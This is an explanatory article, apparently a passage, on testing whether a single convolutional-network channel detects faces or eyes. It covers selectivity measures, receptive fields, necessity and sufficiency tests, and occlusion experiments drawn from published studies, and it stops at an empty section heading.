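# Testing what a single convolutional channel detects by changing its input, with face and eye detectors as the example

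## What a convolutional channel is and what an eye-detector claim says

A convolutional neural network is a model that processes images in layers. Each layer moves small grids of learned weights, called filters, across its input and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer gives a score for each category in the training data, such as "tabby cat" or "minivan". *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture slides, dates these networks' dominance in computer vision to roughly 2012 to 2020. Transformers, another design, have since taken over, but much of the work on what single filters respond to concerns convolutional networks.

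A channel is the output of one filter across the whole image. Researchers often collect the photographs that raise a channel's response the most, and sometimes those photographs share a feature that can be named. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) reports "detectors for human faces" among the 256 channels of one layer. Li and colleagues write that deeper layers tend to learn larger structures, such as eyes and letters. Calling a channel a face or eye detector is a prediction about pictures the network has not yet been shown, and the way to test it is to change the input and measure how the response changes.

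### From filter to activation map

A colour photograph reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a block of weights that covers a small patch of all three grids. The course notes in Stanford CS231n's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* use a filter 5 pixels wide and 5 high, which has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights plus one constant, the bias. The network multiplies each weight by the matching number in the patch, then adds the 75 products and the bias to get one number for the patch. It then moves the filter by a fixed step, the stride, and repeats the calculation. The resulting grid of numbers is the activation map. For an image W pixels wide, a filter F pixels wide, a stride S and P pixels of padding at each edge, the map is (W − F + 2P)/S + 1 numbers wide. A 5-pixel filter on a 32-pixel image, with stride 1 and no padding,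 gives a map 28 numbers wide.

A single row of pixels can show what the sum does. A filter with the weights 1, 0, −1 and no bias subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand one in each group of three. On the row 9 9 9 0 0 0 9 9 9, which shows a dark bar on a light background, its seven outputs are 0, 9, 9, 0, −9, −9, 0. From left to right, the output is positive around the change from light to dark and negative around the change back to light.

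Most convolutional layers then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The row becomes 0, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0. After the ReLU, a patch that gave zero can no longer be distinguished from one that gave a large negative number. If a channel is already at zero, no edit to the picture can lower it further, so a test that removes something has to begin with a picture in which the channel is active.

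Each filter applies the same weights at every position. The first layer of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has 96 filters of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. They move in steps of 4 pixels over an image 227 pixels wide, producing maps of 55 by 55. Stanford CS231n calculates that separate weights for every position would require about 105.7 million parameters, compared with 34,944 with sharing. Filters in later layers work the same way, but their input is the stack of maps from the layer below. A number in the fifth layer is therefore the result of repeated weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU, and nobody can tell from its weights alone what picture would make it large.

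That fifth layer, conv5, has 256 channels, and each produces a 13 by 13 map of 169 numbers. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) studied a near-copy of AlexNet in which channel 151 of conv5 responds to human and animal faces. The other network that recurs in this literature is InceptionV1, a deeper convolutional network from Google that Gorton (2024) calls well studied.

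The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. Feucht and Bau (2024) note in *Neuron Interpretation* that some researchers use "neuron" for a whole filter and its map, while others call the map a channel and keep "neuron" for one position within it. "Unit" and "feature map" are also common. The distinction matters because a claim about a channel covers all 169 positions in its map, while a claim about one position covers only one region of the image.

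### Receptive field and channel score

The receptive field of a number in an activation map is the part of the image that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width, which is 1 plus a term for each layer up to that map. Each term is the layer's filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers below it. The sum includes pooling layers, which shrink a map by, for example, keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. For AlexNet's conv5, the width is 1 + 10 + 8 + 32 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 = 163 pixels.

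Some of those pixels affect the channel more than others. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found that influence follows a roughly bell-shaped curve, so the effective field takes up only a fraction of the calculated one. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) had already measured this difference in AlexNet's architecture in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They placed small random patches across the images that excited a channel most and recorded where the patches changed its response.

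| Layer | Channels | Map | Calculated field (pixels) | Average measured field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.4 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 163 | no figure |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 70.3 |

The measured figures are for the version trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. By interpolation, a typical conv5 channel depends mainly on a region about 60 to 70 pixels across. That region might hold one eye and its surroundings in a tight portrait, and it holds a whole head in a group photograph. So receptive field size rules out neither an eye detector nor a face detector at this depth.

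A test usually needs one number per image, so the channel score summarizes the channel's map as a single number. The two common choices are the maximum and the mean, and they can disagree. A conv5 map with a 50 at one position and zeros elsewhere has a maximum of 50 and a mean of about 0.3. A map with a 1 at every position has a maximum and mean of 1. The maximum ranks the first image far above the second, and the mean reverses the order. A second face that produced another 50 would double the first map's mean without changing its maximum. The maximum suits a test of whether an eye is present anywhere, while the mean is higher for textures that fill the frame. Zhou and colleagues used an average over positions to compare whole layers, and the position of the maximum to locate what excited a single channel.

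### Four claims in one label

"This channel detects eyes" combines at least four claims: that eyes raise the channel's response, that removing eyes lowers it, that little else raises it, and that the response survives changes of size, position, pose and lighting. *Curve Detectors*, a study of InceptionV1 channels that respond to curved lines, similarly gives separate evidence that its channels have no meaningful secondary function and that they tolerate changes in the stimulus. Separating the claims is useful because some can be true of a channel when others are false.

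In a sufficiency test, the experimenter shows eyes alone, or adds them to a picture without any, and checks whether the channel's response rises. In a necessity test, the experimenter deletes the eyes from a picture that excites the channel and checks whether the response falls. The two tests start from different pictures and can give opposite answers.

Two hypothetical channels each score 40 on a complete face and 0 on a blank background. The first responds only when eyes and a mouth are both present. Deleting the eyes from the face lowers its score to 0, but showing the eyes alone also gives 0, so eyes are necessary but not sufficient. The second responds to either eyes or a mouth. Eyes alone give 40, but deleting them from the face leaves the score at 40 because the mouth is still there, so eyes are sufficient but not necessary. Someone who ran only the deletion test would call only the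 first channel an eye detector, while someone who ran only the eyes-alone test would choose only the second.

Zhou and colleagues ran something close to a necessity test on a network's final answer rather than on a channel. They deleted segments of a photograph one by one, each time removing the segment whose loss least reduced the score for the correct category, until the network misclassified the picture. In 87% of bedroom photographs the bed was still there at the end, compared with 28% for the wall and 21% for the window. This suggests that the bed matters most for the answer "bedroom", but it doesn't show which channels carry the information.

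The claim that little else raises the response is about selectivity. It is the hardest of the four to establish because, although one picture of an eye can show that eyes raise the response, no finite set of pictures can rule out everything else. An experimenter can at best try many kinds of image, including some chosen because they might excite the channel without showing eyes, and state how selectivity was measured. Zhou and colleagues asked paid annotators to name the common theme of the 60 image regions that excited a channel most, and defined precision as the share of those regions that fitted the name. About 60% of the channels in each layer had a precision above 75%. This is a reasonable check on the strongest responses, but a channel with high precision could still respond at half strength to thousands of unrelated things. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of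 CNNs* (2020) addresses this problem in AlexNet by measuring how selective the units of conv5 and the layers after it are for the object categories the network learned.

Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 2 of conv5 responds most strongly to dog faces but also responds to flowers on a blanket. The nine images that activate it most are consistent with a dog-face detector, so someone who looked only at those would miss the response to flowers. Channels that respond to several unrelated features are called polysemantic, and Gorton was able to break some of InceptionV1's polysemantic channels into simpler features.

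Tests that transform the stimulus help assess the last claim. The experimenter enlarges the eye, moves it, turns the head or dims the light, changing one property at a time, and plots the response against each. Passing the position test is weaker evidence than passing the others. A filter has the same weights everywhere, so shifting the image shifts the activation map, as Li and colleagues point out, and the maximum stays about the same. This holds less exactly near the borders and for shifts that are not multiples of 16 pixels, the distance between neighbouring conv5 positions. Still, a channel for dark spots passes a position test as easily as a channel for eyes. The architecture does not guarantee tolerance to size, pose or lighting in this way.

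### What else could make a channel respond to faces

Suppose a channel responds strongly to photographs of faces, including animal faces. It may be detecting eyes, or whole faces with their parts in the usual arrangement. It may be detecting something much simpler, a dark disc in a light surround, which describes an iris and the white around it but also a button or a wheel hub. If most of the evidence comes from animals, the channel may be responding to snouts. It may also be responding to the texture of fur or skin, or to something that merely accompanies faces, such as a collar, shoulders or the blurred backdrop of a portrait.

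None of these is far-fetched, given how the network learned its channels. Yosinski and colleagues note that ImageNet has no category for faces, though many of its photographs contain them. Training rewarded whatever helped to tell the 1,000 categories apart and did not specifically reward detecting eyes. Zhou and colleagues add that people have words for the mouth, eyes and nose, but that other parts might be the ones useful for recognition. The channel could be detecting the shading between brow and nose, which has no common name. An experimenter should therefore expect to add to the list of rivals.

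Each rival makes its own predictions about altered pictures. The table gives them for idealised channels that respond to one thing only.

| What drives the channel | Photograph of a face | Eye alone on grey | Face with eyes covered | Drawn black disc on white | Patch of fur or skin | Same scene, face removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | high | high | low | low | low | low |
| Whole face | high | low | reduced | low | low | low |
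| Dark disc in light surround | high | high | low | high | low | low |
| Snout | high | low | high | low | low | low |
| Fur or skin | high | low | high | low | high | low |
| Accompanying background | high | low | high | low | low | high |

Every entry under "Photograph of a face" is the same, so even a thousand more photographs of that kind would not rule out any of the six explanations. Results from real channels will be less clear-cut than the table, because channels respond by degrees and may combine several of these features, and because a cut-out eye includes a little skin.

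### Why photographs cannot decide and edits can

Eyes and faces occur together in ordinary photographs, which makes it hard to tell which one a channel responds to. We can write the channel's score as a × (eyes present) + b × (rest of the face present) + c. If the two always appear together, we can estimate the sum a + b but not a or b separately. A channel that responds only to eyes would then fit the data as well as one that responds only to the rest of the face, no matter how many photographs we used.

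Faces and eyes usually appear together in photographs, but not always. In an imaginary set of 10,000 photographs, 3,000 show a face with its eyes, 6,900 show neither, 90 show a face whose eyes are hidden, and 10 show eyes without the rest of a face. Only the last two groups, 100 photographs in total, help to distinguish an eye detector from a face detector, and they are unusual in other ways. People in sunglasses tend to be outdoors in strong light. Close-ups of a single eye show it much larger than normal and often come from make-up advertisements. If the channel responds weakly to faces in sunglasses, the cause may be the hidden eyes or the glare.

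An intervention breaks the link by creating the missing combinations. The experimenter takes one photograph, changes the eyes and leaves every other pixel alone. Lighting, pose, background and skin are then identical in the two versions and cannot explain a difference between their scores. Chance variation cannot explain it either, because a trained network run under fixed settings gives the same output for the same image each time. But one pair of images tests only one photograph, so the effect has to recur across many before we can conclude much about the channel.

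An edit also changes more than its author intends. A grey patch over the eyes removes them, but it adds four straight edges and a flat region, and it alters the local brightness. For this reason a careful test includes a control image, which receives the same treatment except for the suspected feature: the same patch, say, on the cheek. Let s stand for the channel score. The fall due to the eyes, less the fall due to patching as such, is

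[s(original) − s(eyes covered)] − [s(original) − s(cheek covered)] = s(cheek covered) − s(eyes covered).

The comparison no longer uses the original photograph, only two equally damaged pictures. Similarly, a fair sufficiency test compares an added eye with an added patch of similar size and contrast, rather than with the empty background.

Even a well-controlled edit can distinguish two explanations of a channel's response only if the edit would change the response differently under each. Covering the eyes also removes two dark discs in light surrounds, so a fall in the response is evidence against the channel detecting fur or background, but it doesn't show whether the channel detects eyes or dark discs. To tell these apart, the experimenter has to show the network a dark disc that is not an eye, or an eye without the contrast of a dark disc.

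## Responses to photographs and live video

Researchers usually name a channel before they edit any pictures. They show the network a large set of photographs, or live video from a camera, and name the channel after whatever seems to make it respond. This is how AlexNet's face channel got its name, and how suspected eye channels usually get theirs.

### A face channel in front of a webcam

Yosinski and colleagues wrote a program that displays the activations of a trained network while it processes a photograph or live video. For conv5, it draws all 256 activation maps as small greyscale pictures in a 16 by 16 grid. When the user selects a map, the program enlarges it and shows the nine patches of training images that activated that channel most.

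Channel 151, or conv5_151 in the paper's notation, responded to people's faces. The nine training patches that activated it most strongly all show human faces, but it also responded to a cat's face and to lions' faces in a photograph loaded from a file. Yosinski and colleagues describe it as robust to changes in scale, pose, lighting and context, which a user can check by changing the scene. ImageNet has no face category, and their explanation is that detecting a face gives useful partial information for a later decision. They found channels for shoulders and text in the same layer, and ImageNet has no explicit category for text either.

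The picture of the cat also strongly activated another channel, conv5_111, and the nine training images that activate that channel most are all of cats. The picture alone therefore gives no reason to name the two channels differently. Telling them apart requires showing the network a human face, just as finding out what else conv5_151 responds to requires showing it something other than a face.

Unlike a collection of photographs, live video lets the user intervene. Yosinski and colleagues point out that people can move things around the field of view, cover them and combine them. Someone who puts a hand over their eyes, for example, is roughly testing whether the channel needs visible eyes to respond. The layer is also steady enough for such tests. When the camera shows nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the network's final scores vary with webcam noise, but the paper reports that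 much of the computation in lower layers is more robust.

The user of such a session still gets only an impression, because nobody has recorded the channel's score. When the eyes disappear, the response of an eye channel should fall by a different amount from that of a whole-face channel, but a person watching a small grey square change brightness can't reliably tell a drop of 50% from one of 90%.

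The session also lacks controls, such as the same hand held over the chin, and nobody fixes the stimuli in advance. A user who looks through 256 maps for one that follows their face has already selected the channel for its response, and can keep trying objects until the results fit the name. If each channel had a 2% chance of following a face by accident during a short session, about five of the 256 would do so. Listing the objects and predicted responses before the camera goes on would guard against this. A few lines of code could also save the channel score for every frame.

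Hou, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Object Specific Deep Learning Feature and Its Application to Face Detection*, measured how strongly every conv5 channel responded to faces in a modified AlexNet. They had retrained the network to distinguish photographs containing faces from the same photographs with random coloured noise over the faces. They then took 1,000 photographs in which people had marked the faces with boxes, enlarged each channel's 13 by 13 map to the size of the image, and averaged it inside and outside the boxes. Channel 196 had the highest average inside the boxes, followed by channel 139. The averages outside were small for every channel.

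This is clearly better than watching a display, because all 256 channels were tested on the same images with the same measure. But the retraining encouraged the network to respond to faces, and the 1,000 photographs came from the database that Hou and colleagues had used for it, so the result isn't evidence about conv5_151 in the ordinary AlexNet. The response of channel 196 was highest around the eyes and nose. These are near the middle of a face, where a channel for whole faces would probably peak too, so the location of the peak doesn't suggest that channel 196 detects eyes in particular.

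### What the strongest images leave out

Researchers usually name a channel after looking at the nine images that activate it most strongly. Channel conv5_2 responds to both dog faces and flowers, but its top nine images contain no flowers. The images that Yosinski and colleagues computed to excite the channel partly reveal its response to flowers.

This is unsurprising given how many photographs of dogs ImageNet contains. It has about 1,300 photographs per category, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, put the number of kinds of dog that a network has to distinguish at about a hundred, which makes roughly 130,000 photographs of dogs. Suppose a channel's activation reaches up to 50 for a dog's face and never exceeds 45 for a flower. If at least nine dogs score above 45, a list of the nine highest-scoring images will contain no flowers, and if 900 dogs do, neither will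 a list of 900. Making the list longer therefore helps little when one kind of image is common.

The images that activate a channel most strongly can also suggest too specific a name for it. *Curve Detectors* describes an InceptionV1 channel, 3b:379, for which many of these images show clocks. The channel produces only one number for each patch, which doesn't show whether it responded to the clock or to the curve of its rim. Faces and eyes usually appear together, so a strong response to a face likewise doesn't show which of the two the channel detects.

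A better procedure is to sample images from the whole range of responses. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Curve Detectors*, took a fixed number of images from each 100-unit band of activation. Without seeing the activations, he sorted more than 800 of them by hand into four groups: curves in the channel's preferred orientation, imperfect curves, curves in a clearly different orientation, and images without a curve. The groups separated well by activation, and strong responses came almost entirely from curves.

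Strong responses were very rare, however. The channel was above zero in only 11% of cases, and usually only slightly. When the researchers weighted the groups by how often each activation level occurs, most images labelled as curves had produced a weak response or none. *Curve Detectors* attributes this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. For that reason, it gives no precision-recall curve, which would plot the share of firings that are correct against the share of true cases the channel detects.

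Even a low rate of labelling errors can make an accurate channel look unreliable. For example, if 500 of 100,000 patches contained a clear curve and a labeller mistakenly reported a curve in 1% of the rest, the labels would include 995 false curves and 500 real ones. A channel that responded to every real curve and nothing else would then appear to miss two thirds of all curves. Eyes are small and often blurred in photographs, so labels for a suspected eye channel would need checking for such errors.

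*Curve Detectors* also measures the share of the channel's average response that each group of images contributes. Curves and imperfect curves together account for 55%. Closer inspection showed that many of the remaining images contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. This is plausible, but the researchers already knew that the channel had responded when they inspected the images, so it would be reasonable to ask for a second labeller who didn't know.

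Olah and colleagues write that researchers disagree about whether channels correspond to meaningful features at all, and that people lack clear language to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector. They list photographs from the dataset as one of seven kinds of evidence for a curve detector, alongside drawn stimuli, computed images and the network's weights. Even with all seven, they don't rule out that the channel also responds to a second, rare kind of image.

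### A face neuron with a measured accuracy

Quantifying the whole range of responses requires a test set in which the images that show faces are already labeled. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, ran such a test on a network trained without labels. The network had nine layers and a billion connections. They trained it on 10 million images, each a frame from a different YouTube video, to reconstruct its input using features of which only a few were active at once.

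In the network Le and colleagues used, each neuron received input from a small region of the layer below, as in AlexNet, but neurons at different positions did not share weights, so the network was not convolutional. The face detector they found was therefore a single neuron at one position, whereas a convolutional channel repeats the same calculation across the image.

The test set had 37,000 images, resized to fit the region that the top neurons cover. Of these, 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, and the rest were random ImageNet pictures. For each neuron, Le and colleagues tried 20 equally spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation, classified images with activations above the threshold as faces, and kept the best accuracy.

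| What made the decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% |
| Best neuron after training without faces | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 image patches used as templates | 74.0% |
| Best neuron in the network trained without contrast normalization | 78.5% |
| Best neuron in the full network | 81.7% |

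The 81.7% figure is somewhat inflated because Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and its threshold using the same images they tested it on. The untrained network had the same advantage and reached only 67.0%, which suggests that selection explains a small part of the result. Testing on held-out images would have shown how much selection contributed.

For the template baseline, Le and colleagues took random patches from the training images and measured how closely each test image matched them, pixel by pixel. The best patch gained 9.2 percentage points over always answering "no face", compared with 16.9 for the best neuron, so a fixed image achieved more than half of the neuron's gain. The faces and the distractors also came from different collections, so any consistent difference between them, such as how central the main subject is, could have helped a neuron as much as facial features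 did.

To test whether the neuron depended on faces in the training data, Le and colleagues removed every training image in which a standard face-detection program found a face, then retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, which suggests that the original neuron had learned something from faces. The new neuron still did 7.7 points better than always answering "no face", perhaps because the program missed some faces, or because features learned from other things also distinguish faces from random objects.

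Le and colleagues also tested the neuron's tolerance by shifting and resizing ten face images, taking ten sequences of heads turning in three dimensions from another database, and plotting the average response. They concluded that the neuron was robust to all these changes. The result for shifts is more notable than it would be for AlexNet, because Le's network has no shared weights and had to learn this tolerance.

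Ten faces is a small sample, and an average over ten can stay high even if the response to two or three of them disappears. The experiment also lacked transformed distractors, so a neuron that detects dark blobs on a pale oval might give much the same curves. Research on units that seemed to respond to the number of objects in a picture illustrates the risk of small samples. According to the meta-review of the NeurIPS paper *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), such units also appeared in the network before training, and statistical tests with larger samples found none.

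### Hits, false alarms and the rarity of faces

Accuracy combines missed faces and false alarms, two errors that matter separately. A channel fires when its score is above a chosen threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of faces on which it fires, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of everything else on which it fires. Le and colleagues' neuron made errors on 18.3% of 37,000 images, or about 6,770, but the accuracy figure doesn't show how those errors were split. If all of them were missed faces, the neuron missed about half of the faces, and if all were false alarms, it fired on 28% of the other images.

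The threshold affects both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. In an undated reply on the user forum for Caffe, the software that runs the AlexNet demonstration, Yosinski accepted "greater than 0 after the ReLU" as the definition of a triggered face neuron. A threshold of zero counts even the weakest positive response, so it gives the highest hit rate available after the ReLU and also the highest false-alarm rate.

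How often a firing really indicates a face depends on H, F and the share of images that contain a face, p. Precision, the share of firings that are correct, is

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F].

Faces are rare in random patches of ordinary pictures. When Le and colleagues ran the face-detection program on 100,000 patches of 60 by 60 pixels from their video frames, it reported a face in fewer than 3%. If 3% of 10,000 patches contained a face, a channel with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would fire on 240 of the 300 patches with faces and 485 of the 9,700 without. Only about 33% of its 725 firings would be to faces.

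With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the channel would have a precision of about 90% on Le and colleagues' test set, where 35% of the images are faces. To reach 90% on the random patches, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.27%. Nobody knows how the errors of Le and colleagues' neuron split between missed faces and false alarms, but if it missed 18.3% of faces and fired on 18.3% of non-faces, about 12% of the random patches it fired on would be faces.

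A channel with 33% precision can still be useful to the network, because a firing raises the probability of a face from 3% to 33% and later layers can combine it with evidence from other channels. But a person who treats each firing as a face will be wrong two times out of three. Accuracy also obscures this error rate. The channel is right on 94.6% of the 10,000 patches, but always answering "no face" would be right on 97%.

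Researchers have used several other scores for selectivity. The table shows four of them for this imaginary channel, assuming it outputs 10 whenever it fires and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Calculation | Result for the imaginary channel |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Correct firings divided by all firings | 0.33 |
| Class-conditional mean selectivity | (m − r) / (m + r), where m is the mean response to the preferred category and r the mean response to everything else | 0.88 |
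| Informedness | H − F | 0.75 |
| Overlap score (IoU) | Area where firing and label coincide, divided by the area covered by either | 0.31, counting patches instead of pixels |

The results range from 0.31 to 0.88 for one channel on one set of images. They would differ even more for a channel that outputs 10 for one face in a hundred and 0 for everything else. Its precision would be 1, and its class-conditional mean selectivity would also be 1 because r is zero. Its informedness would be 0.01 because it misses 99% of the faces.

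Informedness runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for a channel that fires equally often on faces and on other images. It doesn't depend on how common faces are, so it is convenient for comparing test sets. But it can be high even when most firings are wrong. Here it is 0.75, although the 485 false alarms make up two thirds of the firings. Reporting H, F and p separately avoids this problem and lets the reader calculate any of the other scores except class-conditional mean selectivity, which also depends on the sizes of the responses.

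The overlap score, called intersection over union, comes from *Network Dissection* (2017), a method that matches channels with labelled concepts automatically, so nobody has to interpret pictures by eye. A shorter paper, *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* (2017), explains that the method treats each channel as an attempt to mark out a concept in an image. The method enlarges the activation map to the size of the image, selects the pixels where the activation is above a threshold, and compares them with the pixels people have labelled. The labels come from Broden, a combined dataset that covers objects, scenes, textures, materials and parts of objects, so an eye can be a candidate concept on its own.

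But the overlap score tends to be lower for small objects. AlexNet's conv5 map has 13 positions across an image 227 pixels wide, so each position corresponds to about 17.5 by 17.5 pixels. Suppose a channel responds to an eye at four neighbouring positions, which cover roughly 1,220 pixels, and the eye itself covers 200. Even if the channel never fires anywhere else and never misses an eye, its overlap score is about 0.16. The coarse grid lowers the score much less for a face that fills 10,000 pixels. A low score for eyes can therefore reflect their small size as well as a fault in the channel, and a fair comparison with the score for whole faces would have to allow for the difference in size.

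### Object categories as a yardstick

Whether hidden channels count as object detectors depends largely on how selectivity is measured. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* compared selectivity measures on AlexNet and found that even the most selective units had low hit rates or high false-alarm rates as detectors of object categories. Other researchers had reported "grandmother cells", units that respond to only one thing, in recurrent networks, which process sequences. None of the AlexNet units came close to being that selective.

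The study then tested units in two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), trained on ImageNet or on Places-365, a collection of scenes. *Network Dissection* had classed these units as object detectors, but their hit rates were again low and their false-alarm rates high. The paper concludes that convolutional networks trained to classify images do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers, and that hit and false-alarm rates assess single units better than the common alternatives.

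This can be reconciled with earlier results because Zhou and colleagues' annotators judged only each channel's strongest responses, while hit and false-alarm rates cover the full set of images. A channel can do well with the annotators and still miss most examples of its category. If "detector" means something that can be relied on for each image, the hit and false-alarm rates are the better measure.

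The conclusion doesn't directly apply to eyes, because object categories are a poor way to test a detector for a part that many objects share. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally large categories. An eye is visible in 90% of the pictures in 400 of them, all animals, and in 10% of the pictures in the other 600. If a channel that detects eyes perfectly were tested as a detector of tabby cats, one of the animal categories, it would have a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 42% and a precision of about 0.2%. Tested against labels for eyes, it would have a hit rate of 100% and no false alarms.

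We would also expect a good face channel to have high false-alarm rates for object categories, so these rates don't count against calling conv5_151 a face channel. But they aren't evidence for that label either, since a channel for fur would also do badly as a tabby detector. Only a test against labelled eyes or faces can show whether a channel detects those better than it detects object categories.

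*Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) compared filters with the hand-marked positions of object parts in the PASCAL-Part dataset and found that 34 of the 105 parts emerged in the network. These were generally parts that are large or that help a great deal to identify the object, such as a torso, a head or a wheel. A part that people can name may therefore have no matching filter, and because eyes are small, there is some reason to be more cautious about eye detectors than head detectors. The paper also considers that a part may be represented by several filters together, in which case a search for a single eye channel could fail even though the layer carries the information.

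More recent work has tested the measures on faces and still found that they disagree. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, examined a VGG-16 network trained to recognise both faces and objects. They applied four criteria to its responses to a standard set of pictures of faces and other things. The face selectivity index requires a response about twice as strong to faces as to other images. D-prime compares the difference between the average responses with how much the responses vary. The other two are statistical tests of whether faces produce higher responses than the other categories.

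Up to 20% of single positions in the activation maps counted as face-selective by the face selectivity index, and no more than 3% by any other criterion. For whole channels, d-prime gave the highest share, up to 35%. Fewer channels counted as face-selective when Lado and Dobs reduced each map to its mean than when they used its maximum.

The disagreement is partly about definition. A channel that averages 2 for faces and 1 for everything else satisfies the index even if its responses vary widely from picture to picture, while a channel with very steady responses of 1.2 and 1 can pass a statistical test without being close to double. Lado and Dobs also ranked channels by how much switching them off impaired face recognition. The index agreed best with that ranking, though the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.29. But when they chose equal numbers of channels by each criterion and trained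 a simple classifier on the responses, it identified individual people about equally well whichever criterion was used. Channels chosen by different criteria can thus carry similar amounts of information about faces, and a high score on any one criterion does not show whether that information comes from the eyes, the outline of the head or the skin.

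## Covering or editing parts of a photograph

A labelled test set can show how often a channel responds to faces, but not which part of the face the response depends on. To find that part, an experimenter can take a photograph that excites the channel, cover one small region at a time and record where the response falls. This method, called occlusion, tests whether each region is necessary for the response.

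### Drawing an occlusion map

The experimenter runs the untouched photograph through the network and records the channel score. They put a plain square patch in the top left corner, run the network again and record the new score. Then they move the patch a few pixels and repeat, row by row, until it has covered every part of the picture. For each patch position p they calculate

fall(p) = s(original) − s(patch at p)

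and colour the photograph according to the result. If the channel scores 10 on the untouched picture and 6 with the patch over the nose, the map shows a 4 at the nose. A negative number means that covering the region raised the response, so something there had been holding it down.

Zhou and colleagues used patches 11 pixels wide and moved them 3 pixels at a time. On a picture 227 pixels wide, a patch has (227 − 11)/3 + 1 = 73 positions in each direction, so one map requires 5,329 runs of the network. That takes little computation for one photograph, but 1,000 photographs need more than five million runs. Moving the patch in larger steps takes less time but makes the maps less detailed.

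The size of the patch matters. An 11-pixel patch hides only a third of the width of a 33-pixel-wide eye, and the rest may be enough to keep the response high. A 60-pixel patch may hide both eyes and the nose at once, and the map then can't separate their effects. It is sensible to start with a patch slightly larger than the suspected feature, then make a second map with a different patch size.

### A channel for faces and an answer about a dog

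Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied occlusion to a modified AlexNet with smaller filters and a smaller stride in its first layer. They moved a grey square over test photographs and, at each position of the square, recorded the probability that the network gave to the correct category. They also recorded the activity, summed over its feature map, of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

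They did this partly to check another of their methods, which runs the layers in reverse to project a channel's activation back to the pixels. They wanted to know whether the projected pattern was what excited the channel. When the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, the channel's activity dropped strongly, which supports the projections.

Zeiler and Fergus show three pictures. In a picture of a Pomeranian, the strongest channel responded to the dog's face. Covering the face lowered both the channel's activity and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the dog's ball was still visible, the network's most probable answer became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct answer most. The last picture contained several objects, including human faces and a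 dog. The strongest channel's activity fell when the square covered the faces, but the probability of the correct answer fell when the square covered the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the mismatch to the classifier's use of many channels.

An occlusion map of the network's answer therefore can't replace a map of one channel. Many heat maps that accompany image classifiers show only which parts of a picture affect the answer. For the last picture, that kind of map alone would not have revealed a channel for faces.

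The picture shows that the channel's response depended on something in the face region, but not what it was. The square hid whole faces, so a channel that detects eyes, skin or complete faces would have given much the same map. Three pictures are also too few to support a general claim about any of the three channels.

Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to describe another layer-5 channel as responding to grass in the background, although the nine image patches that excited it most seemed to have little in common. Occlusion is a good way to check this description. If it is correct, covering the grass in those nine pictures should lower the response a lot, and covering the objects in front of it should lower it only a little.

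Zeiler and Fergus did cover eyes separately, but they were testing whether a whole layer represents the same part of a face similarly in different pictures. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the right eye in all five, then the left eye, then the nose, and, for comparison, random parts of the dog. For each picture, they subtracted the layer's output after masking from its output before, and kept only the sign of each difference. They then measured how often the signs differed between two dogs. A lower number means masking had a more consistent effect.

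| Masked part | Disagreement in layer 5 | Disagreement in layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, hiding an eye changed the output more consistently than hiding a random part. In layer 7 the difference almost disappeared, and Zeiler and Fergus suggest this may be because the upper layers distinguish between dog breeds. Position may explain some of the layer-5 difference. The left eye is in roughly the same place in the five frontal portraits, so masking it affects roughly the same positions in every activation map.

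A consistent change in the 9,216 numbers that layer 5 passes to the next layer could come from many channels that each change slightly, so it doesn't establish that one channel detects eyes. Finding a channel whose score fell in all five pictures wouldn't be enough either. If each channel were equally likely to rise or fall in each picture, about one in 32, or 8 of the 256, would fall in all five by chance.

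### Stripping a picture to what the response needs

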